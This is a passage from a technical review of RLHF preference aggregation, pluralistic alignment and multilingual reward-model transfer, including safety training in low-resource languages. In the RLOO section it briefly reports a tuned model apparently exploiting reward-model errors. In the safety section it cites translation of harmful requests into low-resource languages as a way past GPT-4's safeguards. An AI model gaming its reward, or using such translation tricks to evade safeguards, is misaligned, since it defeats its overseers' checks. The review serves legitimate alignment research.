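The pooled labels would look the same if everyone had identical tastes and picked the shorter answer 60% of the time. In that case, it might be reasonable to give everyone short answers. With only one anonymous label per pair, a developer can't tell this population from one whose members have different tastes.

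The labels also omit how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose annotators rate usefulness from 0 to 1, and 60% of them give a short answer 0.6 and a long one 0.5. The other 40%, who need the full explanation, give the short answer 0.1 and the long one 1. The long answer has the higher average usefulness, 0.70 against 0.40, but the vote is still 60:40 for the short one.

Annotators' mistakes can reveal something about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person picks the short answer with probability σ(κd), where d is how much more useful they find it than the long one and κ is how reliably their choices follow their preferences. At κ = 5, the majority, who only slightly prefer the short answer, pick it 62% of the time, while the minority, who strongly prefer the long one, pick the short answer 1% of the time. Long answers then win 62% of all comparisons. At κ = 50,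 people make few mistakes, and the 60:40 vote for short answers returns. Careful annotators can therefore give less information about the strength of their preferences than careless ones.

### Pooled training as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few customers who need them.

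They prove that when context is hidden, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. For $m$ candidate answers, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each of the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

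With two answers, this is a majority vote. With more, the winner can depend on which other answers annotators compare. For example, a third answer might be a padded version of the long one. If 60% of annotators rank the answers short, long, padded, and the other 40% rank them long, padded, short, the short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a count of 0.60. The long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the padded one always, for a count of 0.70. The reward model now scores the long answer highest, although 60% of annotators still prefer the short one and none rank the padded one first.

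Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer the padded answer to the long one, the long answer's count would fall to 0.40 and the short answer would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons still rank answers by average usefulness if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons in which people always choose the answer they find more useful. They also warn against simply giving strong preferences more weight, because catering to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

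Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and training fits

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about the answer.

To test this, they trained reward models on both halves of HH-RLHF without indicating whether annotators had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. Models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did so 30% to 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their mean score. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution instead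 lowered the rate to 20% in one version and 13% in another, but reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about 2 points. The improvement came from avoiding divisive answers, which is useful for safety but doesn't give people with different tastes what they want.

### How far the result can fall below the best average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss from pooling as distortion, which is the highest achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness a method achieves. In the example of short and long answers, always giving short ones has a distortion of 0.70/0.40, or 1.75.

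Their bounds describe the worst case for a given κ, with usefulness between 0 and 1 and each person choosing by a Bradley-Terry model of their own. If each person labels one pair and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. For example, at κ = 5, suppose 11% of people rate one answer's usefulness at 1 and every other answer's at 0. The other 89% rate that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50:50, so the labels don't show that one answer has about 2.5 times the average usefulness of any other.

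Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) matches this bound. It looks for a model whose answers no permitted alternative would beat more than half the time, and it uses no reward score. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, their worst-case distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, and at most D(κ)². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

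The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the tuned model can hardly ever give, because the starting model almost never writes it. Suppose annotators usually prefer this answer to two others, one mildly useful to most people and one very useful to a tiny minority. The minority's favourite may lose slightly less often than the mildly useful answer, because its few supporters almost always choose it. The reward model then scores the minority's favourite above the mildly useful answer, and the tuned model gives it to everyone.

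This proof requires candidate answers that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the candidates match the starting model's answers, as they roughly do when the SFT model writes them. The bounds also don't measure the loss in any real dataset. NLHF's guarantee concerns the average user, so with a 60:40 split NLHF would still favour short answers for everyone.

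### What annotators disagree about

These results matter only if annotators' disagreements are more than mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After setting aside pairs on which every annotator had little or no preference, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They read samples of these split pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement, more than one of which can apply to the same pair.

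| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

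Underspecified tasks and style contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. Length was the largest source, so a dataset's slight overall preference for longer answers can hide the fact that some people clearly prefer longer answers and others clearly prefer shorter ones. The shares are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers only moderately agreed on the causes.

Reward models scored pairs of answers that split annotators much like pairs on which annotators agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. In theory, training on each annotator's label should bring the scores of a split pair closer together, but scores from models trained this way still didn't distinguish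 split pairs from agreed ones in new data.

Predicting distributions helped identify the pairs that split annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than an agreed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 0.46 and their version of the distributional model scored 0.62, with the same accuracy at predicting individual choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method scored 0.55, but its accuracy fell from 66% to 53%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' version did better partly because it also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong.

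### Why removing contested pairs can also help

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained a new reward model only on those. After RLHF with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to the dataset's chosen one 90% of the time, compared with 80% when the reward model was trained on all the data. Random subsets gave no such gain with Llama-2-7B. Filtering also improved results with two other models and with DPO.

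Their explanation is label noise. A single label records every preference as unanimous, which overstates a 95:5 preference by 5 points and a 60:40 preference by 40, so discarding close pairs leaves more accurate labels.

Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Lin and colleagues use "consistent" to mean that the score gaps are similar in size from pair to pair, not that people agree. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so a small gap could mean that the answers are equally good or that people disagree. Removing such pairs strengthens the preferences that most annotators share, and a single judge such as GPT-4 will probably reward that. Any harm to people with other tastes would appear only if they judged the answers themselves.

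Results generally worsened when Lin and colleagues kept less than 50% to 60% of the data after filtering. They attribute this to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference".

How to treat a split vote depends on whether the annotators made mistakes or have different tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separating these kinds of judgement and choosing annotators, instructions and a method of combining labels for each. Few datasets allow this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that researchers have yet to address what a pooled label measures when several answers are acceptable.

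### Remedies that keep preferences apart

The simplest step is to keep every annotator's label, as Xu and colleagues recommend, though it is still hard to tell genuine disagreement from error. Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings worked better than majority vote, but averaging did almost as well. Keeping the labels separate makes other remedies possible, but a single reward score still combines them.

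*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. It then tunes the language model to raise the reward of whichever group of annotators is worst off at each step.

They tested this with annotators simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with opposing tastes. As the ratio between the groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. In most comparisons, the MaxMin model served both groups better than the pooled models did. But its reward models seem to have been trained on evenly split groups, so the fair comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1, where its advantage was only 1 to 8 points on 50 test prompts.

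Helping the worst-off group is easiest when tastes are compatible. In a smaller test by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the tuned model learned to write reviews that were both. But no answer can be both short and long. If 60% of people want short answers, 40% want long ones, and everyone cares equally about getting the length they want, maximising the worst-off group's satisfaction means giving each length half the time. That satisfies 50% of requests on average, while always giving short answers would satisfy 60%.

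A model given the user's group can avoid this compromise. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group's name to the prompt and give more weight in training to groups with a higher loss. (Their method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) They tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, which raised accuracy for the country where it was lowest. They treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, so they still pooled differing answers within each country.

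In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend NLHF to overlapping groups, such as women and parents, using one comparison from each person. Their method matches the best possible worst-case bound for every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary NLHF. Ordinary NLHF therefore served that group worse than choosing a coffee at random, which scored 1.12.

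Personalised methods estimate a reward for each user. One common design, described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), gives each annotator separate weights on a few shared reward functions, much as Eldagla and colleagues did. Most personalised methods need a user's identity or history. *PerSPL* (2026) aims to reduce the labelling but still requires some comparisons from every user.

The table compares these remedies.

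| Remedy | What it needs | Result in a test | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Works best with several labels per pair | Detection of split pairs in MultiPref rose from 0.46 to 0.62 | Identifies conflicts without settling them |
| Several reward models, worst-off group first | Many comparisons from each annotator | Win rates 1 to 8 points above pooling with simulated, evenly split groups | Expensive, unstable training; can lower the average |
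| More weight for struggling groups | Group labels in training and in prompts | Higher accuracy for the worst-off of five countries | Little gain if groups are equal in size and difficulty |
| A different policy for each group | Group membership in training and in use | Worst-group distortion of 1.08 instead of 1.28 on coffee ratings | Helps little if groups don't predict tastes |
| Personalisation | Usually comparisons or a history from each user | Worked on artificial users, but almost no gain on real annotators | Data collection from every user |

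The information on the resources needed to train several reward models comes from *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine them that needs fewer. The personalisation results come from Eldagla and colleagues. The difference between artificial and real users affects much of this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on three widely used benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users. These users have clear and stable preferences by design, so success with them doesn't show that real people's choices are as predictable.

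Overall results can also hide a failure to serve particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall share of 50%. Detecting the error requires separate results for each group, and these become less reliable as groups get smaller.

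## English-only and multilingual preference data

A person's language normally shows in the prompt, so it is easier to detect than most of the group memberships along which annotators disagree. A model can therefore learn separate preferences for Korean and Portuguese answers instead of averaging them. But most preference data are in English, so developers rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training on one language improves a model in another.

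Adding a language to preference data can mean adding prompts and answers in that language, or adding judgements by people who read it. Community Alignment added both. Most experiments on transfer between languages add only the text and use a reward model to judge the answers, so they can't show what speakers of other languages would contribute.

### One, five or 23 languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started from Aya 23 8B, an open model from Cohere that had been through SFT in 23 languages but not preference tuning. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models generated the candidate answers, and a Cohere reward model ranked them.

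The researchers trained models on 50,000 prompts in English alone, in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese), or in all 23 languages. A larger set had 230,000 prompts, 10,000 in each language. They compared DPO with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an online method. Here, RLOO sampled two new answers to each prompt and rewarded each answer by its score minus the other's.

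GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model with the original on 200 prompts per language. The table shows win rates, with wins minus losses in brackets.

| Training data | DPO, 23 languages | RLOO, 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts, English | 43.3% (+2.7) | 46.4% (+7.5) | 52.0% (+18.5) | 47.5% (+9.0) |
| 50,000 prompts, 5 languages | 43.8% (+4.7) | 54.4% (+18.6) | 50.5% (+22.0) | 55.5% (+25.0) |
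| 50,000 prompts, 23 languages | 47.0% (+9.9) | 54.0% (+16.0) | 44.5% (+8.0) | 53.0% (+16.0) |
| 230,000 prompts, 23 languages | 50.2% (+11.2) | 53.4% (+16.4) | 57.5% (+26.5) | 53.0% (+18.0) |

DPO on English data alone slightly improved the model in other languages, even though it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original model. It won 43.3% and lost 40.6%, and the judge declared the other 16.1% ties. Multilingual data helped more.

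The two methods differed most in languages missing from the preference data. With RLOO, the win rate in those languages was 46.3% after training on English alone and 54.9% after training on five languages. With DPO, it rose only from 42.9% to 43.3%. The five-language RLOO model's average over all 23 languages implies that it won about 53% of comparisons in the languages it was trained on, so it did no better in those than in the missing ones. What it learned from the four added languages was evidently not specific to them.

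RLOO's advantage may not come only from training on fresh answers. The researchers tried several settings and chose a β of 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, which left the RLOO model much freer to move away from its starting point.

DPO's English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when the 50,000 prompts were spread across 23 languages, leaving only about 2,200 in English. This shortage of English examples explains the drop more simply than interference between languages, which is how Dang and colleagues interpret it. The larger run covered the same 23 languages with 10,000 English prompts and had the highest English win rate of all. The drop also amounts to only 15 of the 200 verdicts.

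More data did not help RLOO. When the model was trained on the 230,000 prompts, its answers became much worse after half a pass through the data. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which may be more common in some of the added languages.

DPO's gain from more languages may reflect one crude difference between the paired answers rather than a wider range of preferences. For each non-English pair, the researchers machine-translated one answer from English, and a stronger multilingual model wrote the other directly in the language. The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. The researchers wanted this contrast because it steers a model away from stilted, translated-sounding text. But a DPO model could reduce its loss on most non-English pairs simply by learning to avoid that style, which no English pair could teach. This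 problem doesn't affect RLOO, which used only the prompts and the reward model's scores for new answers.

### English preferences applied to seven languages

If multilingual text is enough, developers could reuse English judgements for other languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this in *CROCO* with two small multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages, and each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language. A reward model built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B, but trained only on English preference data, scored the answers.

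For each prompt, the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average as the rejected one. They then trained each model with DPO on its own answers, either in one language or in all seven together.

The table gives the results of the seven-language training. The benchmark columns show the change in points on EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. The other columns show length-controlled win rates against the same model before tuning, first with a Qwen model as judge and then with Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral.

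| Language | EuroLLM-9B: benchmarks | Qwen judge | Magistral judge | aya-3B: benchmarks | Qwen judge | Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | 53.8% | 51.1% | +0.1 | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Dutch | 0.0 | 58.4% | 55.2% | +0.3 | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| English | +0.3 | 54.9% | 56.9% | +0.4 | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| French | +0.8 | 58.3% | 54.4% | −0.3 | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| German | +1.2 | 56.8% | 54.7% | −0.1 | 62.0% | 53.3% |
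| Italian | −1.3 | 54.5% | 53.9% | +0.6 | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | +0.9 | 57.0% | 53.0% | −0.5 | 61.3% | 54.9% |

The benchmark gains are small, averaging 0.4 points for EuroLLM-9B and 0.1 for aya-3B. The open-ended results look stronger, but only language models judged the answers, and aya-3B's average lead over its untuned version was 11 points under the Qwen judge and less than 2 under Magistral. Magistral is the less accurate judge, choosing the better answer 79% of the time on a multilingual test, compared with 91% for the Qwen judge. But the Qwen judge belongs to the same model family as the reward model that picked the training pairs, so the two may share biases that other readers don't have.

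Some of the improvement carried over to languages that were not in the tuning data. EuroLLM-9B improved by 0.2 to 0.5 benchmark points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish. In separate runs, it also beat its untuned version in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

The text in preference data may not have to be multilingual. When Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tuned EuroLLM-9B on only English prompts and answers, its benchmark scores in six other languages rose by an average of 0.4 points. Tuning on each language's own text raised them by 0.85, but that advantage came entirely from Italian, and English text did slightly better on average in the other five languages.

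The researchers also tried online DPO, on Danish only and with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. It produced no clear gain, while offline DPO gained about 0.6 points. Dang and colleagues found the opposite, and the researchers call their own result only suggestive. Online DPO may have done worse because a model that keeps writing new answers for the same reward model has more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

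*CROCO* and Dang and colleagues' experiment are compatible. Dang and colleagues varied the languages of the prompts and answers, while *CROCO* reused English preferences to rank answers in every language. Neither compared these rankings with labels from native speakers. *CROCO* therefore suggests that a developer without Danish annotators can still improve a model's Danish somewhat, but it doesn't show that Danish annotators would add nothing.

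### Ranking answers and scoring them

English preferences can work in another language because preference tuning depends on differences between scores. As a simplification, suppose a reward model's score for an answer in language $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell(x,y) = a_\ell\, q(x,y) + b_\ell + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $a_\ell$ is how strongly the score follows quality in that language, $b_\ell$ is a fixed bonus for the language and ε is random error. When both answers are in the same language, $b_\ell$ cancels out. The ranking is then reliable if $a_\ell$ is large compared with the error, and no better than a coin toss if $a_\ell$ is close to zero.

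*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and AI judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The models and judges tended to give substantially higher scores in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English, French or Italian. One reward model correctly ranked two answers to a loaded question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian, but it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Such shifts are unsurprising because Bradley-Terry training does not put scores in different languages on one scale.

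The bonus does matter when a developer keeps every answer above a fixed score. When the threshold was set to pass half of all answers, Zhou and colleagues found that the share passing differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The bonus could also distort training if a model sometimes switches language, since an answer might score higher just for being in Hindi. The researchers raise this possibility but tested only answers in the same language as the prompt. This could have affected *CROCO*'s multilingual data, because some of its pairs seem to compare answers in different languages.

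Early tests suggested that a reward model trained in one language could rank responses in another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model for one language to tune a model in another, for summaries and dialogue. Both human and AI judges sometimes preferred the results to those from a reward model for the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on 86,000 English pairs with models trained on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. The English-trained models were more accurate than the translation-trained ones in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average.

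Despite these averages, the English-trained reward model based on Llama did poorly on ordinary Chinese chat, picking the better answer just 54.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the one trained on Chinese translations. The English-trained model scored higher overall because of a 27-point lead on reasoning, a category that includes programming. Without that category, training on Chinese would have scored higher by about 3 points with Llama and 2 with Qwen. Since the Chinese pairs were translations, the comparison also provides little evidence about the preferences Chinese speakers express about Chinese text.

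Hong and colleagues suggest that English training works well because it changes the underlying multilingual model least. They compared the model's internal representations of the same passages in five languages. Training on English kept these representations closest to the original model's, while training on Korean made them most similar across languages. When they used the reward models to label data for DPO, English preferences gave better results than translated ones in three languages and about the same in Chinese.

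### Where the rankings break down

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models and AI judges on a benchmark translated into 23 languages. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of them known to be better. Language models prompted to act as judges scored an average of 3% lower than in English. Reward models with a separately trained score dropped more than 8%, as did the implicit rewards of models tuned with DPO, and the worst model of each of these two types dropped more than 13%.

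The losses were concentrated in chat, where two of the ten best reward models scored about 20 points lower than in English. The average loss on reasoning was about 2 points. One DPO-tuned model, Tülu 2, picked the right answer 73.6% of the time in German and 57.5% in Persian. Gureja and colleagues also found that models often preferred different answers to the same question in different languages, and that more accurate models were not always more consistent.

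Reward models have since improved on this benchmark. The one used in *CROCO* scores 88.2% across the languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the original test. Its preference data were in English, so a better multilingual starting model seems to have closed much of the gap. *mR3* (2025) still describes reward models as weaker outside English and multilingual ones as little studied.

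The benchmark leaves out most of the world's languages, including those where transfer is weakest. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated three preference datasets into four Indian languages, Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and tested two open reward models based on Llama. The reward models picked the preferred answer 53% of the time on average across all 24 combinations of language, dataset and model. For a question about hotwiring a car, one reward model correctly favoured the safe answer in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

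Part of the shortfall comes from the datasets, since HH-RLHF's labels are noisy even in English. But rankings this close to chance are nearly useless for tuning. If the errors are random, the signal in each label is proportional to twice the accuracy minus one, which is 0.76 for a reward model that is right 88% of the time and 0.06 for one that is right 53% of the time. To measure a slight preference with the same precision, a developer would need about 160 times as many pairs labeled by the weaker model. If the errors are systematic, more pairs would reinforce the wrong preference.

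Ghosal and colleagues improved the rankings without retraining the reward models, raising average accuracy to 65%. Their method places labelled examples from related, better-resourced languages in front of each answer. A separate search model learns which examples best separate good answers from bad ones. This model still needs some answers labelled good or bad in the target language. The researchers didn't use the improved scores to tune a language model.

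Some differences between languages would remain even with a perfect judge. In Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues' *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a program checked the answers to mathematics and logic problems, so the reward was equally accurate in every language and required no preference labels. Training on Spanish problems improved French almost as much as training on French did. But training on Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32 points, while training on Telugu, the next best language, raised them by 20.5. Some models also got much worse at tasks with English content after training on Swahili or Telugu. Since the reward was sound, the cause in these cases must lie in the language model or its training.

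### Answers in the wrong language

A model can give a good answer but still fail the user by writing it in English instead of the user's language. Preference pairs written entirely in English do not directly discourage this.

The problem was severe in some early chat models. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measured how often every line of a response was in the language of the prompt. In six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the rate was 94.7% for the pretrained Llama 3 70B but only 12.1% for its chat version. For Cohere's Command R, the rate rose from 85.9% to 99.6%. The training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model can therefore worsen the problem or reduce it. These comparisons cover SFT and preference tuning together, so they don't show which stage was responsible.

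Llama 3.1 raised the rate to 99% across 15 languages, and GPT-4o reached about the same level. Requests that mix languages remained harder. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, Llama 3.1 complied fully 81% of the time and GPT-4o 92%.

When a model is likely to switch to the wrong language, it usually also ranks a token in the right language highly. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where a wrong-language token was a likely next choice. That token ranked first 57% of the time, so always taking the most likely token would not prevent the switch. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, and a program can block wrong-language tokens as the model writes. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) traced such switches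 to failures in a model's final layers. For most languages, editing a small set of neurons there reduced the switches about as much as multilingual tuning did.

Preference data can also directly teach a model to answer in the prompt's language, if the pairs include answers in different languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 UltraFeedback comparisons into each of five languages. For a Korean prompt, their method ranks the good Korean answer first, then the good English one, the bad Korean one and the bad English one. They compared it with ordinary DPO, which used the same English and translated data but never paired answers in different languages.

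The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model for Llama-3-8B. The judge was a version of GPT-5 instructed to penalise answers in the wrong language.

| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60% | 59% | 65% | 46% | 35% |
| Ranking across languages | 62% | 68% | 68% | 62% | 54% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse in Swahili and Bengali, although the training data included both. It also made the two older models in the study worse in these languages, and ranking across languages did not always return them to the SFT model's level. The win rates combine language choice with quality, and the new method also trains the model to imitate the good answer in the target language, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from answering in the right language.

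*TLPO* (2026) counted even a single English word in a response as an error. DPO raised the pass rate from 63% to 73%, and a method that acts on individual tokens raised it to 78%. But all the forms of tuning lowered accuracy on general tasks, perhaps because the models rely on English for some of their knowledge. Many Bengali speakers would accept an English technical term in a Bengali answer, so a developer may not want to suppress English completely.

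### Safety training in English

Weak transfer does the most obvious harm in safety. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. They cite a 2023 test in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, versus under 15% for well-resourced languages.

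Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) changed the languages in the preference data directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models in which other developers had disabled the tendency to refuse, and retrained them with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer declined a harmful request and the rejected one complied. The table shows how often the models still gave harmful answers, averaged over six European languages with more training data and six with less, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

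| Training data | Pairs | 8B, more data | 8B, less data | 70B, more data | 70B, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six languages with more data | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

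Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English is not enough. The 70B results support this conclusion, since the model answered 20% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The 8B results are evidence against it, since that model was safer in the less-resourced languages after English training than after training in all 12.

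The number of pairs also grew with the number of languages, so the model trained on more languages may have benefited from the extra data instead of the extra languages. A fair test would divide 2,889 pairs among the 12 languages, or about 240 each. The models had also already learned to refuse once, so English training may have restored an ability they previously had in other languages. This would make transfer look easier than it is for a model learning to refuse for the first time.

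Safety training can transfer to most languages but fail in one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports results for DPO safety training with English as the source language. On one set of harmful requests, the trained Qwen-3-8B gave harmful answers 95% of the time in Swahili but between 9% and 23% of the time in seven other languages. Llama-3-8B gave them 53% of the time in Swahili and less than 10% of the time in the rest. An average over all eight languages would hide most of the gap between Swahili and the others.

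Researchers disagree about whether such models fail to recognise a harmful request or recognise it and answer anyway. An earlier study trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity in English to detect harmful requests. The classifier worked almost as well in languages with little training data, even though refusals fell from 88% to 44%, which suggests that the models recognised the harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as innocent questions containing violent words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell by less than 0.04 in well-resourced languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in the least-resourced ones.

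*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds only a weak connection between how models represent harm in low-resource languages and in English, though its evidence is correlational. If models recognize harm poorly in these languages, training them to refuse more often in those languages would also make them refuse more harmless requests.

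## Dialects, translated data and local norms

A preference dataset can include a language and still leave out many of the people who speak it. English data contain little text in nonstandard dialects, and much of the data in other languages is translated from English, but neither problem shows up in a count of the languages covered.

### Three kinds of English, before and after tuning

The gap in a model's performance between dialects can widen during tuning even when the model improves on every dialect. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two were the pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other seven were SFT and preference-tuned models built on them.

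The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read a transcript that stopped just before the correct guess, then had to name the secret word.

The pretrained models named it only 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. After tuning, the accuracy gap was as large as 17.1 points, and most of it arose in SFT, as the table shows. Yi, a model from a Chinese company, served as an additional check.

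| SFT stage | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +15.2 points | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |
| Yi to Yi Chat | +7.4 | +2.4 | +4.0 |

Preference tuning changed much less. DPO after Mistral SFT produced a significant further gain in American English, while the preference stage after OpenChat made no significant difference in any dialect.

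The pretrained models almost always failed, so the small gap at the start doesn't show that they understood the dialects equally well. SFT may have exposed an existing weakness by teaching the models to play the game. The transcripts also come from different conversations, and the American hints may have been easier. Yi gained most on Indian English, so a larger gain on American English isn't inevitable.

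### Other languages in an "English" dataset

Ryan and colleagues also tested the models in nine languages and found that some supposedly English training data contained other languages. The SFT data for Tülu 2 was 13.1% non-English, mostly because of ShareGPT. The SFT data for Zephyr, another of the chat models, was 99.9% English.

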